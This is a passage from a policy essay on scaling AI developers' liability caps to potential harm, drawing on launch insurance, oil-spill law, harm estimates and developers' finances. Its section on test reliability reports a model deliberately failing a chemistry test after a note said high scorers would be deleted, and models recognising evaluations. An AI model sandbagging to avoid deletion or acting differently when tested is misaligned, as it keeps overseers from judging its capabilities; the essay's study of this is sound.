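| 1 in 1 million | 5 | $15 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | $90 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 400 | $1.2 billion |

Here the maximum probable loss would be $90 million, and the company would have to buy that much insurance to cover claims by the public. The committee says real estimates are often around $100 million. The FAA leaves out the $1.2 billion accident because it is too unlikely. On its *Financial Responsibility* page, the FAA warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss.

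The law also caps the insurance the FAA can require at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. If insurers around the world offer less than that at a reasonable cost, the cap is the amount they offer.

For claims by the public, the estimate sets how much insurance the company must carry but does not cap its liability, although the government may pay part of a loss above the estimate. For damage to government property, the estimate also works as a cap, which is close to a harm-scaled cap in the strict sense. If a rocket destroys $150 million of equipment at a federal launch site and the FAA required $60 million of insurance, the company owes nothing for the other $90 million unless it committed willful misconduct.

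Launch companies have objected to the 1 in 10 million cut-off. The FAA committee quotes the agency's explanation from its 1996 proposal. The FAA expected the maximum probable loss to be zero at a cut-off of 1 in 1 million, so no insurance would be required, and it did not believe Congress intended that. It therefore chose a lower probability that would produce a reasonable amount of insurance. The committee argued that this choice had nothing to do with the actual risk, and asked for a cut-off of 1 in 1 million. In the example above, that would reduce the required insurance from $90 million to $15 million. As of August 2026, the regulation still used 1 in 10 million.

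The committee's main evidence is that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have not injured any uninvolved member of the public. This is a good record, but it can't settle a dispute about such rare events. Even if every launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries in 1,000 launches would be better than one in three.

The $3 million value of a casualty, by contrast, can be criticized as too low, because the FAA has used it since 1986 without adjusting it for inflation. The committee wanted to keep it, but cites a 2020 federal estimate of $7.5 million per life. Using that number would raise the insurance requirement in the example from $90 million to $225 million. Both disputes are about choices that someone has to make before any simulation can produce a dollar amount.

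### Why a $75 million cap did not protect BP

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest coastal oil spill in American history. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 appeared to limit what BP, the company in charge of the well, owed. According to BOEM (2023), the federal agency that oversees offshore drilling, the act required the company responsible for an offshore well to pay all the costs of removing the oil, but no more than $75 million in damages. The cap was the same for every offshore well, whatever its depth or the amount of oil it could spill.

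BP paid far more than the cap. It created a $20 billion fund after the spill, which had paid claimants about $5 billion, or 67 times the cap, by August 2011. In 2015, BP agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by the federal and state governments, as Smith (2015) reported in *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*. That sum included civil penalties, which the cap never covered, so it is not directly comparable to the cap. BP was still paying in 2025, when its payments on the settlement came to $1.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

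The cap did not apply if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of federal safety rules caused the spill, according to the Environmental Law Institute's handout *Liability Limits Under OPA*. The cap also did not apply to claims under state law. After a disaster on this scale, BP could not be confident of avoiding a finding of gross negligence or a violation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, add that hindsight bias may lead jurors to assume that the company should have seen the spill coming.

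BP waived the cap without waiting for a court to decide, though it denied gross negligence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser attribute this mainly to political pressure, since President Obama had publicly accused BP of "recklessness" and said it must set aside whatever it took to compensate the victims. BP also had a reputation to protect with American drivers who bought its gasoline.

BP's ability to pay also mattered. Its revenue in 2010 was $297 billion, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that damages of this size would have bankrupted almost any other company. Waiving the cap would have done little for the victims if a small driller had caused the same spill.

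If a company expects the government to set aside a cap after a famous disaster, the cap will weaken its precautions less than the simple model of a cap's effect on care predicts. But the cap will also give companies and insurers less of the certainty they want. The shipping treaty's much narrower exception gives them more certainty but leaves victims with less compensation.

Congress has not replaced the offshore cap. Regulators can raise it only to keep up with inflation, and BOEM first did so nearly 25 years after the law passed, raising it to $133.65 million (BOEM, 2014). A later increase, to $137.66 million, was the largest the agency could make without new legislation, according to BOEM's *Increase needed to keep pace with inflation*. In 2023, the limit rose again, to about $167.8 million, less than 1% of the fund that BP set up.

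### A tax on losses beyond a company's means

Viscusi and Zeckhauser wanted Congress to replace the $75 million cap with what they call two-tier liability. They argued that a low cap leads drillers to take too many risks and leaves damages unpaid. They also thought that unlimited liability with no other rules would still let small companies enter the business and take large risks, because those companies would be unable to pay the damages from a large spill.

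In the first tier of their proposal, a well's operator would be strictly liable for the direct losses from a spill. Before drilling, it would have to show that it could pay for a very large spill, using its own assets, insurance and contributions from its partners. They suggest $20 billion for deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico, based on BP's fund, and would vary the amount with how much harm the activity could cause. Without such a precedent, regulators might choose an amount that losses have only a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding in the next decade.

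The second tier is an annual tax on the expected losses that the company could not pay:

tax = probability of a loss above the company's capacity × (average size of such a loss − capacity)

In their example, a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing losses above $20 billion, and those losses would average $50 billion. The tax, which goes into a federal fund, is 1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion), or $30 million a year.

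Together, the two tiers make the operator bear the whole expected cost of these very large spills. The operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing its own $20 billion, an expected cost of $20 million a year, and it pays $30 million a year in tax. The $50 million total equals the expected loss to society. A precaution that halved the chance of such a spill would save the operator $25 million a year if regulators reduced the tax to match. With a $20 billion cap and no tax, it would save only $10 million a year.

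Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe this as abolishing the cap on damages, but they also write that the operator would be liable "up to its financial capacity." In effect, the tax would replace liability for losses beyond what the company could pay.

The tax would be hard to set because regulators would have to estimate the probability and size of disasters that have never happened. If they judged the chance of a very large spill to be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tax would fall from $30 million to $3 million, and the mistake might take decades to discover. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favor strict liability partly because outsiders cannot easily judge how safely a company drills, yet their tax depends on outsiders making a similar judgment. They acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative and that the government would first need to do considerable work on the estimates. Weil and Arnold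 object to a tax on AI risk for much the same reason.

The proposal would also keep small companies out of deepwater drilling. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this because they see no good reason to let a company risk a catastrophe it could not pay for, but they concede that a higher financial requirement reduces competition. When they wrote, offshore operators had to show they could pay between $10 million and $150 million, depending on the facility.

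### What makes a proxy work

Companies, insurers and courts need to be able to measure a proxy for danger and agree on the result. Tonnage and thermal power meet this test because they appear in official documents before any accident. The maximum probable loss meets it less well. The FAA committee complains that the agency refused it full access to reports on the software behind the estimates, so launch companies could not check them. Training compute is closer to tonnage. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the European Union already presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

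A company also shouldn't be able to lower a proxy without making the activity safer. A shipowner can do little to reduce a ship's tonnage except build a smaller ship. A launch company can reduce its maximum probable loss by launching farther from cities, which protects people. But the committee also suggested putting invited spectators who accept the danger into a separate category with a different risk cut-off. That would reduce the required insurance even if just as many people stood near the rocket.

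Sharp thresholds, such as the one at 100 megawatts where the required cover jumps, are particularly easy to exploit. The shipping treaty avoids this problem because each ton above 2,000 raises the limit by only a few hundred SDR.

Finally, the proxy has to be related to harm. Tonnage is a rough guide, since a ship full of furniture has the same limit under the treaty as an equally large ship full of explosives. The reactor formula is better in that it counts the people an accident might hurt. However, it leaves out how safely the operator runs the reactor, so a stronger containment building would not reduce the required cover. The launch estimate is the most closely related to harm because it is based on how a particular rocket might fail and who might be in the way. It is also the hardest to verify and the most dependent on experts' assumptions. Regulators can test those assumptions against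 long experience with rockets, but they have no such experience with the most capable AI models.

Even with a good proxy for danger, lawmakers have to choose the dollar amount. The reactor formula can correctly rank one site as twice as dangerous as another and still require far too little coverage for both. A ceiling can also stop the required coverage from rising where the danger is greatest. The FAA requires at most $500 million of insurance whether it estimates the maximum probable loss at $600 million or $6 billion. If an AI law had a similar ceiling, based on what insurers were willing to sell, a model that could cause $10 billion of damage might have the same liability limit as one that could cause $10 trillion.

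## How the potential harm of an AI model could be estimated

No official document states how much harm an AI model could cause, so a regulator tying the liability cap to that harm would have to choose a way to estimate it.

To set a cap, a legislature could estimate a model's potential harm from its size, its computing power, its developer's revenue, who uses it, how it performs on tests, or what experts think could go wrong. Most proposals to use these measures have a purpose other than a cap. Weil would use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how much insurance a developer must carry. Friedman would use computing power, model size and revenue to divide one company's unpaid damages among its rivals, and Trout would use surveys of experts to set a fee.

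### Computing power and model size

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model's training will use before it begins, and can document the amount afterwards. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

Friedman proposes a formula that combines compute, AI revenue and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). It resembles the formula that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses to charge riskier banks more for deposit insurance. But the FDIC can check its formula against a long record of bank failures, while an AI regulator would have to guess how much weight to give each input.

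Size also becomes a worse guide to danger as technology improves. Friedman warns that a rule for models above a fixed number of parameters could soon miss smaller models with the same dangerous abilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. A compute measure would capture the part of that growth that comes from larger training runs but miss the part that comes from better methods.

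Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. If a developer trained two models with the same compute but removed all the virology papers from one model's training data, the liability cap would be the same for both.

### Revenue and training cost

Lawmakers have already tied maximum fines for AI developers to financial figures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have limited the penalty for a first violation that caused harm to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither figure limits what victims can recover, but a legislature could base a liability cap on similar figures, which an accountant could calculate.

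These figures depend mainly on the size of the company. That makes sense for a fine, which has to be large enough for a rich company to notice, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Google's turnover, for example, comes largely from advertising, and a developer that gives its model away may have almost no revenue, however dangerous the model is. Friedman's narrower measure, revenue from AI products, is better because it partly reflects how much people use the models.

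A cap proportional to training cost could fall even if the potential harm stayed the same. As computing gets cheaper, a second developer could build an equally dangerous model for half the price, and its cap would be half as high.

### Users and access to critical systems

A fault in a popular model could harm many people at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), and considered this dependence the clearest new problem for insurers. The number of users therefore helps in estimating the harm from an accidental failure, much as the nearby population does in the reactor formula.

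The number of users is much less useful for estimating harm from misuse, because a terrorist group needs only one account. A specialized biology model with 1,000 users could be more dangerous than a homework helper with 100 million.

A regulator could also consider what a model has access to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommends asking where people deploy an AI system, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. A model that controls equipment in a power plant can cause damage without a person acting on its answers, unlike a model that only answers questions. However, a developer's customers make many of these choices after release. The estimate would have to change whenever a hospital or utility connected the model to something new, and the developer might not know about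 the connection.

### Weil's insurance requirement and tests of dangerous capabilities

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of a longer law review article, Weil suggests a more direct measure of the danger. Legislatures would require liability insurance that "scales with potentially dangerous system capabilities." Before training, the required amount would depend on the capabilities the developer expected the model to have, and before deployment, on the capabilities that tests had found. The developer could go ahead only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, which would give a more cautious company a say in the decision. Weil made the same proposal in a talk in February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

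There are many tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes some that assess how accurately a model answers questions about making biological agents, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, and whether it can copy itself across the internet. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil and several insurance professionals, recommend that insurers use test scores to help set prices, because AI changes too fast for records of past losses to be a reliable guide.

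The tests produce scores, but a liability cap must be a dollar amount. Developers mostly use the scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. In one framework, a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons if it could help a malicious non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework 0% on whether it expresses risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, because its thresholds include no probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise states some of its main conclusions in words rather than numbers, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low."

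A model's potential harm is particularly hard to estimate in biology. A model could correctly answer every exam question about viruses and still be little help to someone who had never worked in a laboratory. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that AI's contribution is hard to quantify because the data are variable and lab work requires hands-on knowledge. Researchers can measure it by asking some people to attempt a task with the model and others without it, but O'Brien notes that these studies are slow and hard to fit in before a release.

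### Turning test scores into dollars

The most detailed attempt to convert scores into losses is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, using this formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

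An example with invented numbers shows how AI could change the result:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $360 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the loss more than triples. Errors also multiply, so someone who estimated each of the four factors at twice its true value would estimate the loss at 16 times its true value.

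To estimate the numbers for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts what would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test problems. The experts answered, discussed their reasoning and answered again. For all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts. For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of 2025 than with no AI.

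The human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimates of the total increase in losses were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. One human expert gave a number that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and see the method partly as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

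Even if the numbers were right, the formula gives the expected loss, while a liability cap that rises with potential harm requires an estimate of how much harm the model could cause. The $360 million in the example comes from 300 attacks that cost $1.2 million each, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single $360 billion attack would give the same expected loss.

### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Another approach is to describe a disaster and estimate what it would cost. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. These are some of their estimates:

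| Scenario | Estimated loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money by hacking | $2 billion to $5 billion | The original scenario mentions "billions of dollars" |
| Long blackouts in the US and EU | $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion | 5% to 15% of electricity demand goes unmet for three months, at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour |
| Infrastructure failure across the US | $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion | The whole country suffers as much as the areas hit by Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria |
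| An engineered pandemic | $13.8 trillion to $15 trillion | It costs as much as COVID-19 |
| Human extinction | $487 trillion to $600 trillion | The loss equals the world's wealth, or a life is worth $50,000 |

The estimates depend more on the assumptions than on the arithmetic. Hurricane Maria's damage equaled 87% of Puerto Rico's economic output in 2017, so Stix and colleagues applied the same percentage to U.S. output and got $25.4 trillion. Using Hurricane Sandy instead gives a loss about one-twentieth as large. The narrow range for the pandemic is misleading because it comes from two estimates of what COVID-19 cost and doesn't account for how bad an engineered virus might be. A second pandemic scenario, modeled on the Black Death, gives an estimate of $120 trillion. The extinction figure would rise from $600 trillion to $36 quadrillion if it used the $3 million that the FAA assigns to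 each casualty of a rocket launch.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which losses count. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown. Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, so victims could not recover most of that lost output from the developer. A cap based on total economic loss might therefore be far higher than anything a court would award.

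These scenarios show how bad a disaster could be, but Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely one is. This is a problem because general-purpose models have so many uses that almost any highly capable one could contribute to a pandemic in some imaginable way. If regulators always chose the worst scenario, every such model would get the same cap.

The FAA avoids this problem by ignoring launch accidents below a set probability. An AI regulator could do the same, but whether a disaster counted might depend on a guess about its probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. A regulator that ignored disasters with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would count such a pandemic if it were expected every 560 years, but not if it were expected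 every 13,000. Estimates for pandemics involving AI are unlikely to be more precise.

### Asking experts for a number

A regulator could also survey experts, but the best-known surveys cover the risk from AI as a whole, which does not help to distinguish one developer's model from another's. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or higher. These answers are also probabilities, while a cap depends on the size of the loss.

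Experts would still disagree if they were asked better questions, and the regulator would have to combine their estimates. Suppose four experts estimate a model's potential harm at $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The ordinary average is about $2.8 trillion, almost all of it due to the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents when the estimates are written as powers of ten, is about $316 billion. If liability were capped at 10% of potential harm, the developer's maximum liability would be about $280 billion using the ordinary average or $32 billion using the geometric mean.

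### One model, three caps

Imagine a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion that spent $500 million on computing power to train a model. Tests suggest that the model could help attackers cause the blackouts in the table above, which Stix and colleagues price at $2.26 trillion on average. The caps below use the percentages from SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, and an invented 10% for the scenario:

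| Basis of the cap | Calculation | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 10% × $500 million | $50 million |
| Turnover | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million |
| Blackout scenario | 10% × $2.26 trillion | $226 billion |

The highest cap is about 4,500 times the lowest. This comparison is a little unfair, because lawmakers set these percentages for fines and could set much higher ones for a liability cap.

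The measures also respond to different things, which a higher percentage would not fix. Suppose the developer spends another $5 million on an update that lets the model help someone make a virus as costly as COVID-19. The cap based on training cost rises by 1%, to $50.5 million, and the cap based on turnover stays the same. The scenario-based cap rises to $1.44 trillion. Only the scenario-based cap reflects the new danger, but it also depends on the most uncertain estimate.

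Changes after a model's release are harder to account for if the developer has published its weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. Other people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and train it to do new things. An estimate made at release would have to anticipate whatever they might do with it. A regulator could raise the liability cap if the danger increased, but the developer could not then withdraw the model.

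### Whether the test results can be trusted

Capability tests are the best available evidence about what a particular model can do, but they may miss some of it. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. As O'Brien recounts, the model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail, which researchers call sandbagging. The test was designed to provoke this behavior, so it does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

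Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. According to O'Brien, testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. In 43% of its audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which argues that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Those audits examine how a model behaves, not the most it can do, so they are only indirect evidence about capability tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*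 (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A harm-scaled cap would also give the developer a reason to want a low score. Without falsifying anything, it could give the model fewer attempts at each problem or leave out software tools that a real attacker would use. It could also avoid outside testing if the law allowed it. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

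Regulators could require independent tests and give the testers access to a model's internal workings. O'Brien says this access could reveal how the model would behave outside a test. Weil's insurance requirement would give insurers a reason to test the model thoroughly, because an insurer that underestimated the danger might have to pay for the mistake. A regulator would not have this financial incentive, since the victims would bear the loss if it set a cap too low.

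### Would a few broad bands be enough?

A regulator might not need a precise estimate if it sorted models into broad bands, because a test would only have to place each model in the right band. The regulator could, for example, assign each model a potential harm of $10 billion, $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If liability were capped at 10% of potential harm, the caps would be $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion.

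Sorting models into bands by potential harm would work well for easy cases, such as telling a customer service chatbot from a model that can design viruses, but less well near the boundaries. If each band covered a hundredfold range and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, about half of all models could plausibly belong in two bands. With errors of a factor of ten, nearly all of them could. Moving up one band would multiply the liability cap by 100, so the choice of band would matter a great deal, and a developer could profit by keeping its model just below a boundary.

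Very broad bands also lose most of the information that a harm-scaled cap needs. Stix and colleagues sort their scenarios into three categories, and the middle one includes both a $3 billion theft and a $16.7 trillion depression. If all the leading developers' models fell in the top band, the rule would in practice set a high fixed cap for frontier developers and a lower one for everyone else. That may be a sensible policy, but a legislature could enact it without estimating each model's potential harm.

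Bands are more defensible if regulators choose the higher band when in doubt. A developer in too high a band would still owe no more than the harm it caused, while putting a model in too low a band could leave victims with trillions of dollars in unpaid losses. The same rule would cost developers more under insurance requirements like Weil's, because a developer in too high a band would have to buy extra coverage every year even if its model never hurt anyone.

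## Whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

Even a liability cap based on a perfect estimate of a model's potential harm would do little if the developer were judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay up to the cap. A lack of assets leaves victims unpaid and also weakens a company's reasons to be careful.

### How limited assets weaken liability

The standard analysis comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 loses the same amount after causing $100,000 of harm as after causing $30,000. If an injurer has assets y, its costs under strict liability are:

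injurer's cost = x + p(x) × min(h, y)

This is the same formula as for a cap, with the injurer's assets in place of the legal limit, so the earlier results apply here too. In the example with a loss of 100, an injurer takes moderate care only if its assets are at least 60 under strict liability, or 20 under negligence. Shavell shows that this pattern is general. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, care jumps to the best level once the injurer's assets reach a threshold, which is lower than the possible harm.

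Limited assets also encourage companies to do too much of a risky activity. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than its $100 million.

Such a company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The companies most likely to leave victims unpaid are therefore among the least likely to buy insurance.

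The idea that poorer companies take less care has one exception. Precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident, because if an accident happened, victims would take any money it hadn't spent. If the chance of an accident is 10%, spending $1 million on safety costs the company only $900,000 on average. Trout notes that this effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same precaution costs $999,000.

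For a harm-scaled cap, the judgment-proof problem means that the cap stops having any effect above a certain level of danger:

potential harm at which scaling stops = assets ÷ k

If the cap were 10% of potential harm, a developer that could pay $150 billion could not pay its full cap once potential harm exceeded $1.5 trillion. A start-up that could pay $2 billion would reach that point at $20 billion. If its model could cause a $10 trillion disaster, the start-up's cap would be $1 trillion, but it would still have only $2 billion to lose. The rule would therefore be weakest for small companies with dangerous models.

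### Trout's $20 billion test

In the 2025 paper, Trout asked whether the leading AI companies could pay a sudden $20 billion in damages. Trout chose this amount because it is about the most coverage a company can get by combining several of the largest insurance policies. It is not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay for a catastrophe, because each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups probably couldn't. Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million, and most of such companies' assets are software, reputation and the knowledge of employees, who can leave.

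OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. OpenAI probably did not have $20 billion in cash, so it would have had to raise money from investors after causing a disaster. Trout thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might also be able to raise the money "if its investors aren't spooked."

Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI less likely to be judgment-proof, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. But as a shareholder, Musk could have let xAI go bankrupt and kept the rest of his fortune.

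### The same test at the end of 2026

Anthropic's finances have changed so much that it would now pass the test. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings give several measures of its wealth:

| Measure | Anthropic | Could it pay victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter | Only what remains after costs, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million |
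| Cash, short-term investments and an available credit line | $146.6 billion on September 30 | Mostly yes, but borrowing on the credit line adds to the company's debts |
| Money from selling new shares | About $79 billion in November | Yes, until the company spends it |
| Market value | $1.5 trillion | Only by selling more shares, at whatever price investors would pay after a disaster |

The revenue, loss and liquidity figures are from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The share sale and market value figures are from *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The sale raised $81 billion in total, but part of that went to existing stockholders who sold their own shares.

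Net assets, which are what a company owns minus what it owes, would normally be the best single measure of what it could pay. Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its net assets. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Such an adjustment can make a company with plenty of cash look nearly bankrupt.

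Anthropic's September liquidity and the proceeds of its November share sale add up to about $226 billion, so it could easily pay $20 billion. Paying $200 billion would take almost all of that money, and the company has promised to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within 12 months.

OpenAI's financial position is still uncertain and may have worsened. Its revenue growth has reportedly stalled (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its annualized revenue at $50 billion and its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI bases the revenue figure partly on projected customer usage, so it is not money the company has already received.

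Landymore also cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If investors hesitate to give OpenAI that much to grow, they would probably be even less willing to give it that much to compensate victims, though it may have enough cash from earlier rounds to pay $20 billion in damages.

### Losses of $200 billion and $16 trillion

In the next table, $200 billion is the cap Trout proposed in 2024, and $16 trillion is the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The entries are rough judgments based on the figures above.

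| Developer | $20 billion | $200 billion | $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Probably, over several years | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Perhaps, with new money from investors | No |
| OpenAI | Uncertain | Unlikely | No |
| Smaller start-ups | No | No | No |

A company can pay a large judgment over time. BP was still paying its 2015 oil spill settlement a decade later. A $200 billion debt spread over 20 years would be $10 billion a year before interest, which a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue could probably afford.

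A company with a high market value can also raise money by selling new shares. Suppose Anthropic's business were still worth $1.5 trillion after a disaster and it needed $200 billion for the victims. It could raise the money by selling new investors about 13% of the company. If the disaster reduced the value of the business to $300 billion, the new investors would want two-thirds of it. If the business were worth less than $200 billion, even selling the whole company would not raise enough to pay the victims.

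Market value is therefore least reliable when victims need the most compensation. After a catastrophe, customers might leave, and a government might order the developer to shut down its models. A three-month blackout might provoke these reactions, but a hospital's mistake with an AI model would not.

No developer could pay $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value in November was about 9% of that amount. The company has warned investors about losses on this scale. In its filing, it cites "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026) and warns that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

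### Assets that victims could not reach

Victims may not get everything a bankrupt developer owns, because other creditors have claims too. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and that total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

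In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a data center, are generally paid first from the value of that property. Victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose a developer has $100 billion left after those lenders are paid, and owes victims $200 billion and suppliers $300 billion. The victims have 40% of the remaining claims, so they get $40 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar they are owed.

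A developer may not own some of the valuable equipment it uses. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic’s S-1 reconstructed from the record*, an investor newsletter, describes a reported deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the chips would still belong to the other company. Businesses often finance equipment this way, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the arrangement to avoid liability, but the chips still could not be sold to compensate victims.

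A developer that wanted to avoid liability could set up a subsidiary, a company it owns, give it $1 billion, and have it release a dangerous model. After a $100 billion disaster, the victims could take the subsidiary's $1 billion, but they could reach the developer's money only if the developer had itself been careless or a court disregarded the separation between the two companies. Courts seldom do the latter, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell points out that states such as Delaware typically do not require a new corporation to have a minimum amount of money.

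Companies in other industries appear to have used this method. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The paper studied industries that exposed workers to substances that cause disease many years later, when a small company may no longer exist.

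A harm-scaled cap would be especially easy to defeat, since even a $1 trillion cap would be irrelevant if the developer moved its model to a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could respond by making the parent company liable too. Shavell says this reduces risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary, both of which would normally be true of an AI developer.

### Evidence from Texas and Fukushima

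Trout cites two studies as strong evidence that limited assets lead companies to take more risks with the environment. One is by Ringleb and Wiggins, and the other is Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which examined oil and gas producers in Texas.

Producers sometimes went bankrupt without plugging their wells or cleaning up pollution. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring every producer to post a bond, which the state could use to pay for the cleanup. Boomhower compared the industry before and after the change. If limited assets had been encouraging producers to take risks, the rule should have affected small companies most, because large ones already had enough to lose.

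The results fit this prediction. In an early draft, Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, mostly small companies with worse environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 5%, while the largest producers did not change their output. Water pollution and other environmental problems also decreased sharply.

Boomhower's study is more relevant to AI start-ups than to Google. It shows that small companies behave differently when they have to cover more of the harm they cause. The harms it studied were local and common enough to measure. Nobody has comparable evidence on companies that have hundreds of billions of dollars but might cause trillions in damage.

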